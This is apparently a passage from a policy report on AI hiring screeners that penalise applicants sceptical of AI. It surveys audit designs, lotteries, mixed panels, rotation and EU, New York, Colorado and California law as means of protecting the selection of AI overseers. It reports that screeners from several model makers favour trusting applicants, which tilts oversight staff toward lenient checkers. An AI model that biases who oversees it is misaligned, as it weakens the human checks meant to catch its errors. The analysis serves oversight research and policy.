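A paired test measures which applicants the screener favours. Learning who ends up on the staff is more delicate, because the insurer has to measure people. If recruiters could see how applicants answered a question such as "Do you trust AI?", it would become a loyalty test: applicants would guess which answer was wanted, and managers could use it to turn away critics. An outside body could instead ask the question after the hiring decision and publish only totals for large groups, since even a total can reveal what individuals think in a department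 of 20. The totals would be imperfect because some sceptics would probably refuse to answer. If forty insurers that each hired 20 overseers a year pooled their results, they could protect individuals. They could also reach, in a single year, the roughly 780 new employees needed to detect a fall in the share of careful checkers from 50% to 45%.

Testing how well applicants check AI outputs avoids most of these problems because it measures ability. The insurer could give every shortlisted applicant a set of AI outputs, some of them wrong, and count both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they reject. Since checking outputs is part of the job, the result can openly count towards the appointment. Such a test can both remove a bias and select directly for scrutiny. Its main drawbacks are that experts must spend time writing the test items, and the items need replacing before applicants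 share the answers.

### Appointing and organising overseers

The insurer could also keep AI out of appointments to oversight posts. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each of the 400 applications for head of risk would need about 33 hours, which is little time to spend choosing the person who controls which AI tools the company buys. A company that recruits graders by the thousand couldn't review all their applications by hand.

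Human-only selection is not reliably fairer, however. Danish recruiters who ignored an AI's recommendations treated women slightly worse than did those who used the recommendations and then searched for themselves. Human recruiters may have a sceptic penalty too, but no one has measured it. The survey of reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning also found that people don't always obey a ban on AI.

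Another proposal is to screen applicants with a different model from the one the new employee will oversee. This would do little about the sceptic penalty, since models from four companies all showed it. It makes more sense as a protection against conflicts of interest. A vendor that sells the insurer both its claims software and its screener benefits if the screener favours lenient overseers, even if nobody at the vendor intends this.

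Research on pollution audits shows how much such interests can matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with a pollution limit. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much choosing the auditors independently contributed.

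Lotteries among qualified candidates also limit a screener's influence, because small differences in its ratings stop mattering. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A panel decides which proposals meet the standard, and the council picks the winners from these at random. In a survey of applicants by Liu, Choy and colleagues (*The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, 2020), 63% of respondents accepted the method for these grants and 25% opposed it.

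Lotteries suit grants better than hiring, because grant reviewers often can't agree which of several good proposals is best. In hiring, suppose the screener passes the best 200 of the insurer's 400 applicants and a lottery picks the 30 whom the recruiter reads about. If the screener had Claude 3 Haiku's preference, about 17 of the 30 would be trusting, compared with about 20 if the screener picked the top 30. But the average rating of the 30 would drop from 1.9 standard deviations above the pool's average to 0.8. If sceptics check half a standard deviation better than trusting people, the additional sceptics would improve average checking by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The lottery would be worthwhile only if the screener's ratings had almost no relation to how well people check (a correlation below about 0.04).

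Mixed panels can reduce the damage even if hiring remains biased, and the best evidence for them comes from juries. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, analysed more than 700 trials in Florida. When the jury pool had no Black members, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member, even though that person often didn't serve on the jury. Similarly, including one sceptic might change how a whole committee reviews an AI tool.

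Evidence from academic hiring is less favourable. In *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017) studied about 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain. Additional women on the randomly selected committees did not help female candidates. In Italy, men graded female candidates more harshly when a woman sat on the committee. An employer therefore can't assume that putting one sceptic on its selection panel will get more sceptics hired.

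Fixed terms for overseers do not offset a biased screener, because faster turnover brings the staff to their eventual mix sooner without changing that mix. If overseers served five-year terms, about 20% would leave each year, and half of the change would happen in roughly three years instead of just over four. Correcting the screener would also affect the mix sooner. Terms are more useful against habit, since they replace people who have stopped looking closely. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found some support for this in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, a study of Chinese accounting firms. Auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a partner's last year before a compulsory change and in the successor's first year.

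Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight among people with different tasks, and sometimes among different organisations. For example, an operator can watch individual outputs, a specialist can review borderline cases, and a compliance officer can monitor whether operators and developers are talking to each other. If an organisation recruits these people in different ways, one biased screener can't affect all of them. But everyone may assume somebody else is checking, so Gaube and colleagues want organisations to assign each task explicitly.

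### Laws on AI in selection

Laws on AI in hiring focus on transparency and on discrimination by characteristics such as race and sex. None of the main laws mentions attitudes to AI.

| Law | Applies | Selections it covers | Research grants and peer review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | Hiring, promotion, admissions | Not listed |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Since July 2023 | Hiring, promotion | Not covered |
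| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Employment, education | Not listed |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | From 1 January 2027 | Employment, education | Not listed |

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that select or promote people as high-risk because they affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties include human oversight, so the insurer will need people to oversee the screener that helps choose its overseers.

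The European Commission's guidance *Employment* interprets the act's high-risk category broadly. It includes tools that rank candidates, even if recruiters can override them, because the ranking is a main input to the recruiters' decision. It also includes tools that rank self-employed people for work, which could matter for platforms that recruit freelance graders of AI output. One example relevant to AI's critics is a background check that can flag "controversial online activity" and push an applicant down the list. The act regulates such a system but doesn't forbid employers from counting public criticism of AI against someone.

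The same guidance exempts software that looks for bias in past hiring decisions, if it uses anonymised data and doesn't influence current candidates. The guidance's example concerns decisions made by people, so it is unclear how far the exemption would cover software that audits an AI screener. Software that helps applicants tailor their CVs is outside the high-risk category, so these duties don't apply to the tools that give AI-written applications their advantage.

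The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists systems that evaluate applications for admission or determine eligibility for scholarships, so a model that awarded doctoral scholarships might be covered. A model that scored an established professor's project proposal or reviewed her manuscript probably wouldn't be, because neither decision is about access to education or a job.

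New York City's law requires an independent audit of each tool every year, a public summary and notice to candidates. The audits compare outcomes only by sex and race, so they would miss a penalty against candidates who are sceptical of AI. Many employers may not publish audits. *Null Compliance* found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers theirs.

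Colorado replaced a stricter AI law before it took effect. The new version drops a duty of care and compulsory impact assessments and relies on disclosure instead, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer must notify applicants that it uses AI in a way that materially influences decisions, and must describe the AI's role within 30 days of rejecting someone. The rejected applicant can then correct false personal data, but can't demand a correction of the score itself. She can also request the system's name and version and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

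The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not default to the AI's output. This standard is sensible, but people who review a biased ranking often reproduce its bias without noticing. The law also has gaps that matter for oversight. It covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship, which could exclude many contractors who grade AI. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. The detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the date the duties take effect.

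Two provisions could still help someone test a screener. Developers must notify employers of updates that are likely to change the system's output, so the insurer would know when to repeat its paired test. Developers and employers must also keep records for three years, including the version of the system, so an auditor could find out which version rejected a particular group of applicants.

California's privacy rules are narrower in some respects and stronger in others. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only if the AI's output replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A recruiter's review counts as human involvement only if she understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Under that test, the insurer's recruiter is involved in the decisions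 about the top 30 applicants but arguably not in those about the other 370.

Applicants in California will be able to ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced. The answer could show a rejected sceptic that she received a low score, but not what her score would have been without the remark about checking. Businesses must generally let applicants opt out or appeal to a human, but they can be exempt if they use the system only to assess ability for a job and it works without unlawful discrimination. Separate civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply California's existing ban on employment discrimination to automated systems. Like the other laws, they protect listed characteristics, which do not include views on AI.

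### Opinions about AI as protected beliefs

Most rejected sceptics would probably have a weak case if they argued that the screener discriminated against them because of their beliefs. British law protects philosophical beliefs, and in the 2009 case of *Grainger v Nicholson* a tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify. But it also required a belief to be more than an opinion based on currently available information. The view that today's AI makes mistakes and needs checking is that kind of opinion, since a sensible person would give it up if AI stopped making mistakes. Someone who believes that a machine should never decide a person's fate, however accurate it is, would have a better case.

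The EU's main directive on equality at work covers religion and belief but not political opinion, although some member states protect it. Federal employment law in the United States covers religion, including some moral convictions that people hold as strongly as a faith, but not political views. California, however, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, so someone who lost a job there for campaigning for a ban on automated benefit decisions might have a claim. The woman who rechecked refusals at her last job was following a working method, which few courts would consider political.

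Penalising applicants for scepticism about AI could be indirect discrimination. If women or older applicants were more likely to express doubts about AI, the penalty would reduce their chances as a group, and many discrimination laws would require the employer to justify it. The bias audits required in New York might then detect part of the penalty, but only where it led to different outcomes by sex or race.

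The same uncertainty affects surveys of applicants' attitudes. EU data-protection law restricts the use of information that reveals political opinions or philosophical beliefs. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for some data processing that detects bias, but it is unclear whether this would cover questions about AI. A test of how well people find errors reveals much less about their beliefs, which is another reason to prefer it to a survey.

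### Employers who want staff to use AI

Many employers would object that they want people willing to use AI, and they are usually entitled to want that. A claims handler who refuses to open the company's software can't do her job, and a law that protected all scepticism about AI could force the insurer to hire her. Strict sceptics also have a drawback as overseers, since they reject more correct output.

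But the objection justifies a preference for people who use AI, not for people who accept its output unchecked. GPT-4o's instructions described the sceptic in the hiring experiment as someone who considers AI a useful tool that often makes things up without strict oversight, not as someone who refuses to use it. An employer can test whether a screener distinguishes between these attitudes by giving it three versions of an application, from people who differ only in how they treat AI: one avoids it, one uses it and checks the results, and one uses it and relies on the results. If the screener ranks both users above the person who avoids AI, it is doing what the employer wants. If it also ranks the user who relies on the results above the one who checks them, for a post that includes approving AI tools, the employer has a reason to change the screener.

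The insurer could accept a preference for AI enthusiasts in its sales department and use stricter selection methods only for oversight posts. That would keep costs down, but some of today's sales staff will later become managers who approve software. Testing how well people check AI when they move into such posts can catch some of the effects of earlier selections without applying the stricter methods to all of them.
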